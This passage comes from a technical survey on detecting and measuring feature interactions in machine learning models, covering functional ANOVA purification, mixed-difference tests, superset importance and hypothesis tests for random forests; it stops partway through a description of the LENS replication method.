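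This contradicts a theorem in the paper, which implies that the amount still to be moved at least halves with every step. With a correlation of 0.99, halving it would take 69 steps. The algorithm still converges if every combination has a positive probability, so the theorem is wrong only about the speed. In simulations with equal or random weights, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first round moved almost everything, but random weights don't produce the strong correlations that slow the algorithm down.

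*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes another way to separate main effects from a pair term. We fit a sum of two main effects to the pair term, subtract the fit from the pair term, and add it to the existing main effects. This finds both corrections together instead of alternating between rows and columns.

### What purification changes in fitted models

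Lengerich and colleagues tested the algorithm on two kinds of additive model. The first uses boosted trees of depth two, so each path through a tree has at most two splits. A tree that splits on x1 and then x2 goes entirely into the table for that pair, including any effect x1 has by itself, so the raw main effects can be badly incomplete. The second, GA2M, fits the main effects first and then fits the pair terms to what is left over.

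They trained both kinds on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict either reoffending or the risk score from COMPAS, a commercial system that courts use in bail decisions. Many raw main effects from the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in the other models. After purification, the boosted trees agreed much more closely with the other models. The choice of weights changed the size of the effects considerably, although the paper is inconsistent about whether any signs also changed.

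In boosted trees fitted to California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this and showed that it came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The third dataset, MIMIC-III, covers patients in intensive care, and the models predicted whether they would die in hospital. Purification barely changed the effect of age in GA2M, but it substantially changed the effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many of the model's interactions. Around a blood urea nitrogen value of 50, the shape of the purified effect depended on the weights. So fitting main effects first doesn't guarantee that the pair terms are pure. The purified curves were also rougher than the raw ones, because the pair terms had hidden some of the noise.

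These comparisons use graphs, but the paper also reinterprets a simulation study with exact coefficients. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests could detect interactions between genetic variants, and the results looked discouraging. The effects they simulated look different after purification with equal weights.

| Type of effect | Formula | Slope of x1's main effect | Slope of x2's main effect | Pair term when x1 = x2 |
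|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | x1·x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Modifier | x2 + x1·x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| No interaction | x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Synergistic | x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The interactions are all the same size, but the main effects are three times as large in the synergistic case as in the interaction-only case. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests could find interactions, and found them more easily when the main effects were strong. The factor of three depends on the equal weights. If independent variants each occurred in a fifth of people, the slopes would be 0.2 in the interaction-only case and 1.2 in the synergistic case, a factor of six.

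Another test of the algorithm used the function (1 − λ)·log(x1·x2) + λ·x1·x2, whose interaction shrinks to zero as λ does, with inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The logarithm splits into a sum of one term in x1 and one in x2, so the pure interaction should be λ·(x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2). The algorithm found the same pattern for every non-zero λ, and its strength grew with λ. At λ = 0, the algorithm found no interaction.

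### Building the condition into the model

Park and colleagues build neural networks whose terms always average zero over each of their inputs, treating the inputs as independent, rather than correcting a model afterwards. They measured how much the terms varied between fits and compared the results with those of NAM and NBM, two existing additive networks that lack the constraint.

| Models with main effects and pair terms | Range of scores on nine datasets |
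|---|---|
| Constrained networks | 0.026 to 0.053 |
| NAM | 0.047 to 0.089 |
| NBM | 0.038 to 0.081 |

The constrained networks were the most stable on all nine datasets. But they were also the most stable on eight of them when all the models had only main effects. In that case, only constants can move between terms without changing the function, so some of the improvement probably comes from other features of the design.

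A test on three synthetic functions measured how well the estimated importance of each term separated terms that were in the function from terms that were not. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The constrained networks scored 1.00, 0.94 and 0.96, while the unconstrained networks scored between 0.31 and 0.52, which is about chance or worse.

In 2020, Lengerich and colleagues released their algorithm in the open-source library InterpretML, whose *purify* function applies it to a given table and weights. The library also contains explainable boosting machines, a popular implementation of GA2M, but *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* noted in 2023 that these machines didn't purify their own terms. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same algorithm to tree ensembles with larger interactions.

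### Decomposing a term again

Purity can also be defined without variance, by decomposing a term a second time. If a term is purely an interaction between x1 and x2, the second decomposition should return the same pair term and no main effects. Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition idempotent if, for every function and every group of variables S, decomposing the term on S returns that term on S and zero for every other group.

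They prove that a linear decomposition is idempotent exactly when its removal operators are separable, meaning that removing two groups of variables in turn gives the same result as removing both at once. Suppose first that the decomposition is idempotent. Removing a group T from f leaves the sum of the terms that involve no variable in T. By idempotence, removing another group T′ from this sum leaves only the terms that also involve no variable in T′. Removing both groups at once gives the same result.

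For the converse, the term on S can be written as the alternating sum of F_U over the subsets U of S. By separability, removing a group T turns each F_U into F_V, where V contains the members of U that aren't in T. If T shares no inputs with S, nothing changes. If T contains some xj from S, the subsets with and without xj give the same F_V with opposite signs, so the sum is zero. Removing T therefore either leaves the term unchanged or deletes it, and the recursion then returns only the original term.

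Anchored and ANOVA decompositions are idempotent by this result. The marginal decomposition is minimal but generally isn't idempotent. Gevaert and Saeys show this with x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where both inputs have mean zero and c = E[X1·X2].

| Group | Term of x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | Term after decomposing the pair term again |
|---|---|---|
| none | c | 2c |
| x1 | x1 − c | −c |
| x2 | x2 − c | −c |
| x1, x2 | x1·x2 + c | x1·x2 + c |

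If we keep only x1, the marginal rule gives x1, because x2 and x1·x2 both average to zero when x1 is fixed. If we keep no inputs, it gives c, so the main effect of x1 is x1 − c. Decomposing the pair term again gives a constant of 2c and two main effects of −c, which cancel only when we add them up. The decomposition of this function passes the test if c is zero, as it is when the inputs are uncorrelated.

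Here only constants end up in the wrong place, but with three inputs, main effects can too. Let x1, x2 and x3 be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, and decompose x1·x2·x3. Keeping only x1 leaves 0.5·x1, and keeping x1 and x2 leaves 0. The marginal term on {x1, x2} is therefore −0.5·(x1 + x2), which contains no interaction. Minimality allows this because {x1, x2} is a subset of {x1, x2, x3}, the group that the function needs.

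### Whether idempotence is enough

Gevaert and Saeys point out that idempotence, their own criterion for purity, is too weak. The trivial decomposition is idempotent, since decomposing its single term returns the same term, yet nobody would call that term a pure interaction. Requiring minimality as well doesn't solve the problem. We can put all of f into terms on the groups of its minimal dependency structure and set the terms for all smaller groups to zero. This rule is minimal and idempotent, but it gives x2 + x2·x3 a single pair term, so the separate effect of x2 is included in the interaction term. They conclude that a precise definition of purity is still an open problem.

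Linearity excludes that counterexample. A linear minimal rule gives x2 a main effect when it decomposes x2 alone, so it must include the same main effect when it decomposes x2 + x2·x3. But even rules that are linear, minimal and idempotent can give different decompositions. Anchoring has all three properties for every baseline, and the baselines (0, 0) and (0, −2) gave x1 main effects with opposite signs at the start of this section. The generalised functional ANOVA also has all three properties whenever it is unique, because each of its terms meets the condition that defines the decomposition.

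A linear minimal rule needs a reference, such as a baseline or a distribution. Suppose a rule didn't depend on where we put the zero of x3, and apply it to x2·x3 with both inputs ranging over all real numbers. Moving the zero turns the function into x2·x3 + a·x2 for some nonzero number a. The main effect of x2 doesn't involve x3, so it should stay the same. But by linearity and minimality, it changes by a·x2, apart from a constant. A baseline or a distribution avoids this contradiction because it moves along with the zero.

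Later work hasn't found a definition that avoids this choice. Fumagalli and colleagues call every term from the recursion a pure effect, whichever removal rule produced it, so the spurious pair term −0.8·x2 that the conditional rule gives for f = x1 also counts as pure. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* says that pure effects are unique only for a fixed reference distribution. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also notes that the terms depend on the chosen distribution, and uses the observed data.

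The definition by Lengerich and colleagues is therefore still the most useful one for anyone who can specify the population they care about, but it becomes fragile when the inputs are strongly correlated. For two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.8, the pure interaction in x1·x2 accounts for only 5% of the product's variance. The rest goes into main effects of about 0.49·(x1² − 1) and 0.49·(x2² − 1), even though x1·x2 contains no squares. At a correlation of 0.95, the interaction's share is 0.3%.

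A small estimation error can then hide the interaction or create one. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) makes the same point about models fitted to data: as inputs become more correlated, larger interactions become harder to tell from smaller ones, and when a model must use one or the other, the selection may be arbitrary. The paper leaves open exactly when data can distinguish them.

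## Tests on functions that can be queried without noise

Whether a group of inputs interacts doesn't depend on the choice of weights or baseline, although the main effects do. If we can query f at any point and get its exact output, we can test for the interaction without first computing a decomposition. Most trained models meet this condition because they always return the same output for the same input.

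### The mixed-difference test

To test a group z, we pick an old and a new value for each input in z and hold the other inputs fixed. We then query f at all 2^|z| combinations of old and new values, add the outputs for combinations with an even number of old values, and subtract the others. The result is the mixed difference of f for z.

For x1 + x2·x3, with old values of 0 and new values of 1, the mixed differences for two of the pairs are

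{x2, x3}: (x1 + 1) − x1 − x1 + x1 = 1,

{x1, x2}: (1 + x3) − x3 − 1 + 0 = 0.

For a pair, this is the four-query check from the section on minimal decompositions, and it works for groups of any size. If z doesn't interact jointly, f is a sum of functions that each leave out some member of z. If one of these functions leaves out xj, we can pair up the queries that differ only in xj. The function has the same value at both points of a pair, and these values enter the mixed difference with opposite signs, so they cancel. The mixed difference is therefore zero at every point, so a single non-zero value proves that some group in the minimal structure contains z.

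Conversely, suppose the old values are fixed and the mixed difference is zero for all new values and all settings of the other inputs. Then the output with every input in z at its new value equals a sum of the other outputs, with plus or minus signs. Each of those other outputs has at least one input in z fixed at its old value, so it doesn't depend on that input. Therefore f is a sum of functions that each leave out some member of z, and no group in the minimal structure contains z.

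The test also separates functions that have the same interacting pairs. For x1·x2·x3, the mixed difference of all three inputs between 0 and 1 is 1, because the output is 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3, the output is 3 when all three inputs are 1 and 1 when exactly two are, so the mixed difference is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. (On a computer, rounding can turn an exact zero into something like 10⁻¹⁶, so in practice the test needs a small tolerance.)

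### Measuring the size of an interaction

The superset importance of z is the total variance of all ANOVA terms whose groups contain z. If the inputs are independent, we can compute it from mixed differences. We draw the old and new values, and the values of the other inputs, at random from the input distribution. Then

superset importance of z = (average squared mixed difference) / 2^|z|.

To see why, let g be the sum of the super-z terms. The other ANOVA terms each leave out some member of z, so they cancel in the mixed difference, which is therefore the same for f and g. This difference is a sum of the values of g at 2^|z| points, with plus and minus signs. When we square it, the square of each value averages to the variance of g. The cross products average to zero because any two of the points have different, independently drawn values for some xj in z, and g averages to zero over xj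 whatever the other inputs are. The average square is therefore 2^|z| times the variance of g.

For {x2, x3} in x1 + x2·x3, the mixed difference is the product of the change in x2 and the change in x3. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, each squared change averages 1/6, so the superset importance is (1/36)/4 = 1/144, which equals the variance of the ANOVA term (x2 − 1/2)·(x3 − 1/2). The variance of the whole function is 19/144, so the interaction accounts for about 5% of it.

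With 1,000 random draws (4,000 queries), the standard error of this estimate is about 7% of the true value. For {x1, x2}, every draw gives exactly zero, so the estimate has no sampling error.

Hooker's 2004 measure is how far f is from the closest sum of functions that each leave out at least one input in z. When the inputs are independent, that sum omits exactly the ANOVA terms that involve every input in z, so the measure equals the total variance of those terms. Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating Mean Dimensionality of Analysis of Variance Decompositions*, call this quantity superset importance. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt (2014), in *Total interaction index*, use it to screen pairs of inputs.

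*Total interaction indices for the decomposition of functions with high complexity* describes another way to compute the index for a pair. We fix all the other inputs, find the variance of the pair term of the remaining two-input function, and average over the fixed values. For x1·x2·x3 on the unit cube, fixing x3 at c leaves c·x1·x2, whose pair term has variance c²/144. Since c² averages 1/3, the index for {x1, x2} is 1/432. A quarter of this comes from the three-way term, because the index includes every interaction that involves both x1 and x2, including those with other inputs.

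For a single input, superset importance is the total variance of the terms that contain it. Summing this over all inputs counts a term on k inputs k times. Dividing the sum by the variance of f gives the mean dimension, the average number of inputs in a term, with each term weighted by its variance. For x1 + x2·x3, the mean dimension is (12 + 4 + 4)/19, or about 1.05.

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, point out that the mean dimension requires only d such quantities instead of 2^d − 1 variances. One round takes d + 1 queries if we change each input in turn from a shared starting point, and 2d if we use fresh points for every input. Fresh points can still be worth the extra queries if f is a product of factors with occasional extreme values, since an extreme shared starting point would affect the estimates for all the inputs.

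They apply this to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The scores it converts into probabilities have mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. Every non-constant term has at least one input, so a mean dimension of 2.0 implies that groups of more than ten pixels account for at most a tenth of the variance. The minimal structure could still be a single group of all 784 pixels, because it includes interactions of any size.

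### Searching for the minimal structure

We could find the minimal structure by testing every group of inputs, but most of these tests are unnecessary. If a group interacts, so do all its subsets, so we can rule out a group as soon as we find a subset that does not interact. The following search uses this rule.

1. Test each input by itself and discard the irrelevant ones.
2. Test every pair of the remaining inputs.
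3. Test a group of three only if all its pairs interact, a group of four only if all its triples interact, and so on.
4. Stop when there are no groups left to test, and keep the interacting groups that don't lie inside another interacting group.

The groups we keep form the minimal structure, because a group interacts exactly when it is a subset of some group in that structure.

Hooker's 2004 search uses the same rule but applies a threshold to the importance scores instead of requiring exact zeros. The rule still works because adding an input to a group can't increase its superset importance. Any term that contains the larger group also contains the smaller one.

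Hooker's ten-input test function shows how many queries this saves. Its minimal structure is {x1, x2, x3}, {x4}, {x3, x5}, {x7, x8, x9, x10}, {x2, x7}. The table gives the number of queries for one choice of old and new values, assuming that no test misses an interaction.

| Group size | Groups tested | Groups that interact | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 11 | 144 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
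| 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The total is 220 queries, but many of them repeat. If we fix the inputs outside a group at their old values, by the time we test that group we have already queried every combination in which only some of its inputs have new values. Each group then needs one new query, and the total falls to 53, including one for the starting point. Testing all groups would take 1,024 queries.

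The number of queries depends strongly on the size of the largest group. If 20 inputs all interact jointly, the search must go through all their subsets, which takes 2^20 queries, or about a million, for each choice of values. With many inputs, even testing only single inputs and pairs takes many queries, up to 307,721 per choice of values for 784 pixels.

Correctly guessing which variables interact can shorten the search. If we suspect that x7, x8, x9 and x10 interact jointly, we can test them first, using 16 queries. A non-zero result shows that the ten pairs and triples inside the group also interact, so we don't need to test them separately.

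### Why zeros at sampled points are not a proof

A non-zero mixed difference proves that two variables interact, but a zero is evidence only about the points queried. Suppose x1 and x2 are uniform between 0 and 1, and f is 1 if both are above 0.99 and 0 otherwise. The mixed difference is non-zero only if exactly one of the two values drawn for x1 is above 0.99, and likewise for x2. This happens in about 1 in 2,550 random draws, so 1,000 draws all give zero with probability 68%, even though the interaction accounts for 98% of the function's variance.

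The problem gets worse with larger groups. Let f be 1 if 20 binary inputs are all 1, and 0 otherwise. All 20 inputs interact jointly, but until we query the one combination where the output is 1, we can't tell f from the constant function 0. With continuous inputs, no finite number of queries is enough, since a function can always be zero at every queried point and have a spike somewhere else.

If 3,000 random draws all give zero, we can still be 95% confident that fewer than 1 draw in 1,000 would give anything else. For a pair of inputs and a function with outputs between 0 and 1, the mixed difference is at most 2 in size, so the superset importance is then below 0.001. This bound may be good enough for a model whose predictions vary a lot, but the corner function would easily meet it because its total variance is only 0.0001.

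For an actual proof of absence, we need to assume something about f. One option is to limit the size of its interactions. Foucart and Shao (2026), in *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms*, consider functions of d inputs with n possible values each. If no more than s inputs interact jointly, the function has

Σ C(d, r)·(n − 1)^r, summed over r from 0 to s,

free parameters, where C(d, r) is the number of groups of r inputs. They also give a set of exactly this many points that determines f, namely the points where at most s inputs differ from a reference value.

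With ten inputs, three values each and no interaction beyond pairs, this comes to 201 points out of 59,049. An anchored decomposition uses these points for its constant, main effects and pair terms. Because the decomposition is minimal, its larger terms are all zero, so the 201 outputs determine the whole function. If a pair term is zero at these points, it is zero everywhere and the pair doesn't interact. But we can't tell from these outputs whether the function has interactions beyond pairs.

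### Testing many groups at once

Even if we know that no interaction involves more than two variables, testing the pairs one by one takes about d²/2 queries. *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (Tyagi and Vybiral, 2019) shows that far fewer are enough if only a few pairs interact and the terms are smooth.

They split the inputs into two sets, A and B, and take a mixed difference in which all the inputs in A move together, as do all those in B. With old values of zero, the four outputs give the sum of all the anchored pair terms that have one input in A and one in B. For x1 + x2·x3 with A = {x1, x2} and B = {x3}, moving from zero to (a, b, c) gives

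(a + b·c) − 0 − a + 0 = b·c.

The main effect of x1 has disappeared, and what remains is the interaction between x2 and x3.

Such a sum doesn't show which pairs contributed to it. So Tyagi and Vybiral repeat the measurement several times, each time swapping the old and new values of about half the inputs, chosen at random. A pair term changes sign if exactly one of its inputs is swapped, so each measurement is a sum of the same terms with different signs. Finding the terms is then a compressed sensing problem, which means recovering a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero.

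A single split misses any pair with both inputs on the same side, so the procedure uses several splits. Ten are enough for 1,000 inputs. If we number the inputs in binary, using ten digits, and split them once by each digit, at least one split separates every pair, because any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit.

If k pairs interact, the number of queries needed to find them grows in proportion to

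k·log(d²/k)·log(d).

For ten interacting pairs, going from a thousand inputs to a million increases the number of queries by a factor of about 4.4, while the number of possible pairs grows a millionfold. The method saves queries but not computation, because the recovery step still uses a list with an entry for every possible pair.

The formula leaves out a constant that can be large. Tyagi and Vybiral repeat the measurements on a grid of points fine enough to detect every interaction. They assume that each term reaches some minimum size somewhere and can't change too quickly. If the minimum is 0.9, a term such as x2·x3 with inputs between −1 and 1 requires 225 grid points. A term that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, like a smoothed version of the corner function, requires more than 700,000.

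For larger groups, the procedure looks for the largest interactions first. Suppose these involve three inputs. Splitting the inputs into three sets and taking a mixed difference cancels the main effects and pair terms, so only three-way terms are left. After finding those, the procedure sets their inputs to zero and looks for pairs among the remaining inputs.

This works only if no input belongs to interacting groups of different sizes. Hooker's ten-input function doesn't meet this condition, since x3 belongs to both {x1, x2, x3} and {x3, x5}. After removing x1, x2 and x3, the procedure could not find the interaction between x3 and x5. The bottom-up search doesn't have this restriction.

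The number of queries also grows with the square of the number of interacting groups of three or more, and exponentially with the size of the largest group. Some exponential growth is unavoidable even for infinitely smooth functions. Tyagi and Vybiral cite a result that approximating every such function of d inputs to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of 2^(d/2) queries.

### Derivatives instead of differences

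If f is smooth, the mixed difference for a group is the integral of its mixed derivative over the box between the old and new values. So the mixed difference is zero everywhere exactly when the mixed derivative is. For x2·x3, the derivative with respect to x2 and then x3 is 1 everywhere, and integrating it over a square with sides of length 1 gives the mixed difference of 1.

Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, use these derivatives to build a graph whose vertices are the function's relevant inputs. An edge connects two inputs if their mixed derivative is non-zero somewhere. They prove that the inputs of every non-zero term in an anchored or ANOVA decomposition form a clique, meaning that every two of them share an edge.

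The graph gives an upper limit on the minimal structure, because it records only pairwise interactions. To confirm a three-way interaction, we need the derivative with respect to all three inputs.

Ba and colleagues also prove a bound for derivatives that are small but not zero. If each input ranges over an interval of length 1, a term that contains x1, x2 and k other inputs is at most 2^k times the largest value of the function's mixed derivative with respect to x1 and x2. For a function of seven inputs, if that derivative never exceeds 0.001, no term that contains both x1 and x2 exceeds 0.032.

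*Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening* (Roustant, Fruth and colleagues, 2014) relates the average squared derivative to variance-based measures through a Poincaré inequality, which bounds a function's variance by a constant times its average squared slope. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1, applying the inequality to each input of a pair in turn shows that the pair's superset importance is at most the average squared mixed derivative divided by π⁴. For x2·x3, the bound is 0.0103 and the true value is 0.0069.

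A small mixed derivative therefore guarantees a small interaction, but the interaction can also be small when the derivative is large. The function 0.01·sin(100·x2)·sin(100·x3) has a mixed derivative as large as 100, although its output never exceeds 0.01.

Derivatives can also miss interactions completely if the function isn't smooth. A decision tree's output is constant between its split points, so all its derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even if the tree has many interactions. The second derivatives of a piecewise-linear neural network are also zero wherever they exist. The mixed-difference test works for both kinds of model.

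### Searching for coordinates with fewer interactions

Since the minimal structure depends on the choice of coordinates, we can also look for coordinates that give a function fewer interactions. Ba and colleagues allow only rotations and reflections, so that each new input is a weighted sum of the old ones. This excludes the trick of using the function's own output as an input, but it is enough to make x1 + x2·x3 additive. If u = (x2 + x3)/√2 and v = (x2 − x3)/√2, then

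x1 + x2·x3 = x1 + u²/2 − v²/2.

Every quadratic function also becomes a sum of one-variable functions under some rotation of its inputs. Its second derivatives form a constant symmetric matrix, which a rotation can always diagonalize. For other functions, this matrix changes from point to point, and no single rotation may diagonalize it everywhere.

The search uses first and second derivatives of f at a sample of points and has three steps. First, it finds the directions in which f never changes and rotates them into irrelevant inputs. Next, it looks for a rotation that divides the remaining inputs into as many blocks as possible, with no interactions between blocks. Finally, it rotates the inputs within each block to make as many mixed derivatives zero as possible.

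Standard matrix methods handle the first two steps. The last step is much harder because gradient-based methods can't minimise the number of non-zero entries directly. Ba and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation, but this can have local minima, so the result depends on where the search starts.

To test the last step, Ba and colleagues generated sets of matrices with a known pattern of zeros and hid the pattern with a random rotation. The table shows how many patterns out of 100 the search recovered from exact data. Gradient descent moves from one rotation to another, whereas the Landing method can temporarily leave the set of rotations, which reduces the computation at each step.

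| Inputs in the block | Gradient descent, random starts | Gradient descent, coarse grid of starts | Landing, random starts | Landing, coarse grid of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 98 | 99 | 87 | 91 |
| 4 | 86 | 94 | 57 | 84 |
| 5 | 71 | 93 | 37 | 85 |

Trying a grid of starting points helps, especially with larger blocks. With the finest grid, gradient descent recovered all 100 patterns for blocks of four inputs. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the square of the block size. Generating the finest grid for blocks of four took 168 seconds. For blocks of five, Ba and colleagues used only the coarsest grid, which took 24 seconds.

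The Landing method probably looks worse here than it is, because an entry had to be below 10⁻⁹ to count as zero. In a test with slightly noisy matrices, where the threshold was 10⁻⁴, the two methods did about equally well, and with the coarse grid both recovered 93 patterns for blocks of five.

Ba and colleagues then ran all three steps on 50 functions with 10 to 15 inputs. Each function was a sum of products of two single-input functions, in blocks of two to four inputs. They again applied a random rotation. With derivatives at 100 points per input, the first two steps always found the correct number of relevant inputs and the correct block sizes. The failures came from the last step and were less common with finer grids.

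They examined two functions of seven inputs more closely. One of them was

5·exp(−(x1 − 1)²)·(x4 + 1) + 7·sin(2·x1)·x7³ + 10·cos(2·x2)·(x5 + 3).

The function's minimal structure is {x1, x4}, {x1, x7}, {x2, x5}, so 18 of the 21 pairs don't interact. After a random rotation, every pair had a non-zero ANOVA term, and even the smallest reached 0.25. The search found coordinates in which 18 mixed derivatives stayed below 10⁻⁴ everywhere and two of the seven inputs were irrelevant, as in the original function. When a small bumpy function was added before the search, 17 mixed derivatives stayed below 10⁻⁴.

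The other function had 16 pairs without an interaction. The search brought the mixed derivatives for 15 of these pairs below the threshold everywhere, or 14 with the added bumps. When the derivatives were judged by average size instead of maximum, the count was 15 in both cases, so the search left at least one interaction that the original function doesn't have. The exact minimal structure would include even a tiny leftover interaction, so a search for better coordinates needs a tolerance for small interactions even when the function's outputs are exact.

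## Tests on models fitted to data

The search in the previous section works on any model we can query, including one fitted to data. But people often fit a model to learn about the process that produced the data, and the model can have different interactions from that process. It can pick up an interaction from noise in its training sample, or miss one because too few cases reveal it. We can investigate the model's interactions with queries, but which interactions the data support is a statistical question, and the answer depends on the noise, the number of cases and how the inputs vary together.

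### Traces of almost every pair

Even a small decision tree can contain an interaction that the data lack. Suppose x1 and x2 are each −1 or 1 and the true function is 3·x1 + x2. A tree with three leaves splits on x1 first, because x1 matters more, and has one split left for x2. If it uses that split where x1 = 1, it predicts 4 or 2 there, depending on x2, and −3 wherever x1 = −1. This tree equals

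3·x1 + x2/2 + x1·x2/2.

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) generalizes this example. If the learning algorithm makes the same splits on every sample, it creates the same false interaction however much data we collect. Boosting adds trees to correct the errors of earlier ones, but the corrections rarely cancel the interaction exactly.

One of their experiments shows how common such traces are. They fitted boosted trees to data with 30 inputs, which form 435 pairs. Ten of those pairs were true interactions, but the fitted model had a measurable interaction on 364. The ten true pairs were the strongest, and some of the false ones were 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker in mean square than the weakest true pair. The exact minimal structure has to cover all 364 pairs.

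In a fully connected neural network, each hidden unit typically applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the inputs all interact jointly unless the weights happen to cancel. The minimal structure is then a single group containing all of them. This result is correct, but almost any other network of the same design would give it too.

So we need a tolerance, such as a minimum superset importance. In the previous section, a tolerance for rounding errors was often enough. Here it has to reflect how large an interaction must be to matter, and we can't determine that size by mathematics alone.

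### Refitting without the interaction

One way to test whether data support an interaction is to forbid it in the model and see whether predictions get worse. Sorokina and colleagues train one model without restrictions and another that can't combine xi and xj, then compare their errors on held-out data. They divide the increase in error by the standard deviation of the output, and count the result as evidence of an interaction if it exceeds three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's error, estimated from ten runs with different random seeds.

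The restriction must not damage the model in other ways, which rules out a single decision tree. If a tree splits on xi at the root and we forbid it to combine xi with xj, it can never use xj. Its accuracy then drops even if the two inputs don't interact.

Additive Groves avoids this by adding up many trees, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained. To forbid an interaction between xi and xj, the algorithm trains two versions of every tree, one without xi and one without xj, and keeps the better one. The resulting model is a sum of functions that each leave out xi or xj, as the definition of no interaction requires. For a group of k inputs, the algorithm trains k versions of each tree, each without one of the inputs.

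Sorokina and colleagues tried this on Hooker's ten-input function with 1,000 training points. They first removed x6, which the function doesn't use, and x8, which had almost no influence on the output. The eight remaining inputs form 28 pairs, of which eight interact. The method found six of these, one of them only barely, and no false ones. It missed {x3, x5} and {x7, x10} because x5 and x10 vary over a small range and their interactions hardly affect the output. It also found the three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3, but couldn't recover the group {x7, x8, x9, x10}.

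With exact queries, 53 outputs can be enough to find the whole structure of this function, including the weak interactions. The refitting method instead identifies the interactions that noticeably improve predictions, and it needs a new model for every group. For a simulated robot arm with eight joints, Sorokina and colleagues tested 70 groups and found that six joints all interact together, while the other two don't interact with anything.

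We can also compare models that allow interactions up to a given size. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) train an ordinary network, use it to score groups of inputs, and build an additive model with a small network for each group that scores well. They consider a larger group only if enough of its subsets scored well. The table shows their results on the MIMIC-III hospital data, which has 32,254 cases and 30 inputs. The score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

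| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Main effects only | 0.848 |
| Groups of up to two inputs | 0.855 |
| Groups of up to three inputs | 0.856 |
| Groups of up to five inputs | 0.856 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.844 |

Interactions between pairs of inputs improve the score slightly, and interactions among larger groups add almost nothing. The unrestricted network, which can combine all 30 inputs, does worse than the model without interactions, so any large interactions it contains don't help it predict new cases. A larger dataset might still support some of them.

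Better predictions don't prove an interaction either. In one simulation, Gao and Sun ranked the pairs of inputs with a method called FAST, then used the error on validation data to choose how many to add to an additive model, up to 20. Only three pairs truly interacted, but the procedure added 20 in every run. Most of the false pairs included one input with a main effect, and the pair term improved the predictions by fitting some curvature that the main effect had missed. Such a comparison is therefore reliable only if the model without the interaction fits the main effects well.

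### Hypothesis tests for random forests

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random subset of the data. If these subsets are small enough, the forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed from one dataset to the next, and we can estimate their covariance from the trees. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, by Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker, uses this to compute p-values for interactions.

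With two inputs, the test evaluates the forest on a grid, for example at four values of each input. It then removes the row and column averages from the 16 predictions, as purification does with equal weights. For an additive function, all 16 results should be zero apart from sampling error. The test combines them into one statistic that accounts for their covariance, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. If there are other inputs, the test repeats this removal at several settings of them.

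In simulations with 500 observations and little noise, the test wrongly rejected additivity for x1 + x2 in 4.7% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. It detected the interaction in x1 + x2 + x1·x2 in 99.8% of datasets. A linear regression that already included the product term did about equally well, with a false rejection rate of 4.8% and a detection rate of 100%.

The test has much less power when there is more noise. The next table shows how often it detected an interaction in samples of 500 observations with inputs between 0 and 1.

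| Function | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 8.5% | 70.2% | 100% |
| x1·x2·x3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 94.8% |

The noise is given as a standard deviation; x1·x2·x3 itself has a standard deviation of 0.15. A finer grid, combined with random projections that compress its many predictions into a few numbers, raised the middle figure for x1·x2 to 92.7%, but the one for x1·x2·x3 was still only 2.8%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against an interaction.

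Mentch and Hooker also applied the test to data on changes in the wood thrush population. The inputs were mercury deposition, acid deposition, soil pH, elevation and abundance.

| Interaction tested | Test statistic | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| The three pollution inputs with elevation and abundance | 52.3 | 16.9 |
| Mercury with acid deposition | 41.0 | 21.0 |
| Soil pH with mercury and acid deposition | 36.4 | 21.0 |

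Ornithologists had suspected the interaction between mercury and acid deposition but were unsure about soil pH. The first test changes all three pollution inputs together from low to high values, so it can't show which of them interacts with elevation or abundance.

The p-values account for how much forests vary between samples, but not for an error that all the forests share. If every forest made the same mistake as the three-leaf tree, the test would detect a false interaction, and more data could make it more significant. This wasn't a serious problem in the simulations, where the test detected a false interaction in at most 6.6% of datasets. The paper recommends choosing grid points away from the edges of the data and from individual training points, because deep trees can fit noise there and create false interactions.

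### Replicating an interaction in a second model

Gao and Sun count an interaction as real if it appears again, and is strong enough to matter, when the same learning algorithm is trained on independent data. Their method, LENS, splits the data into three parts and trains one model on the first part and another on the second.

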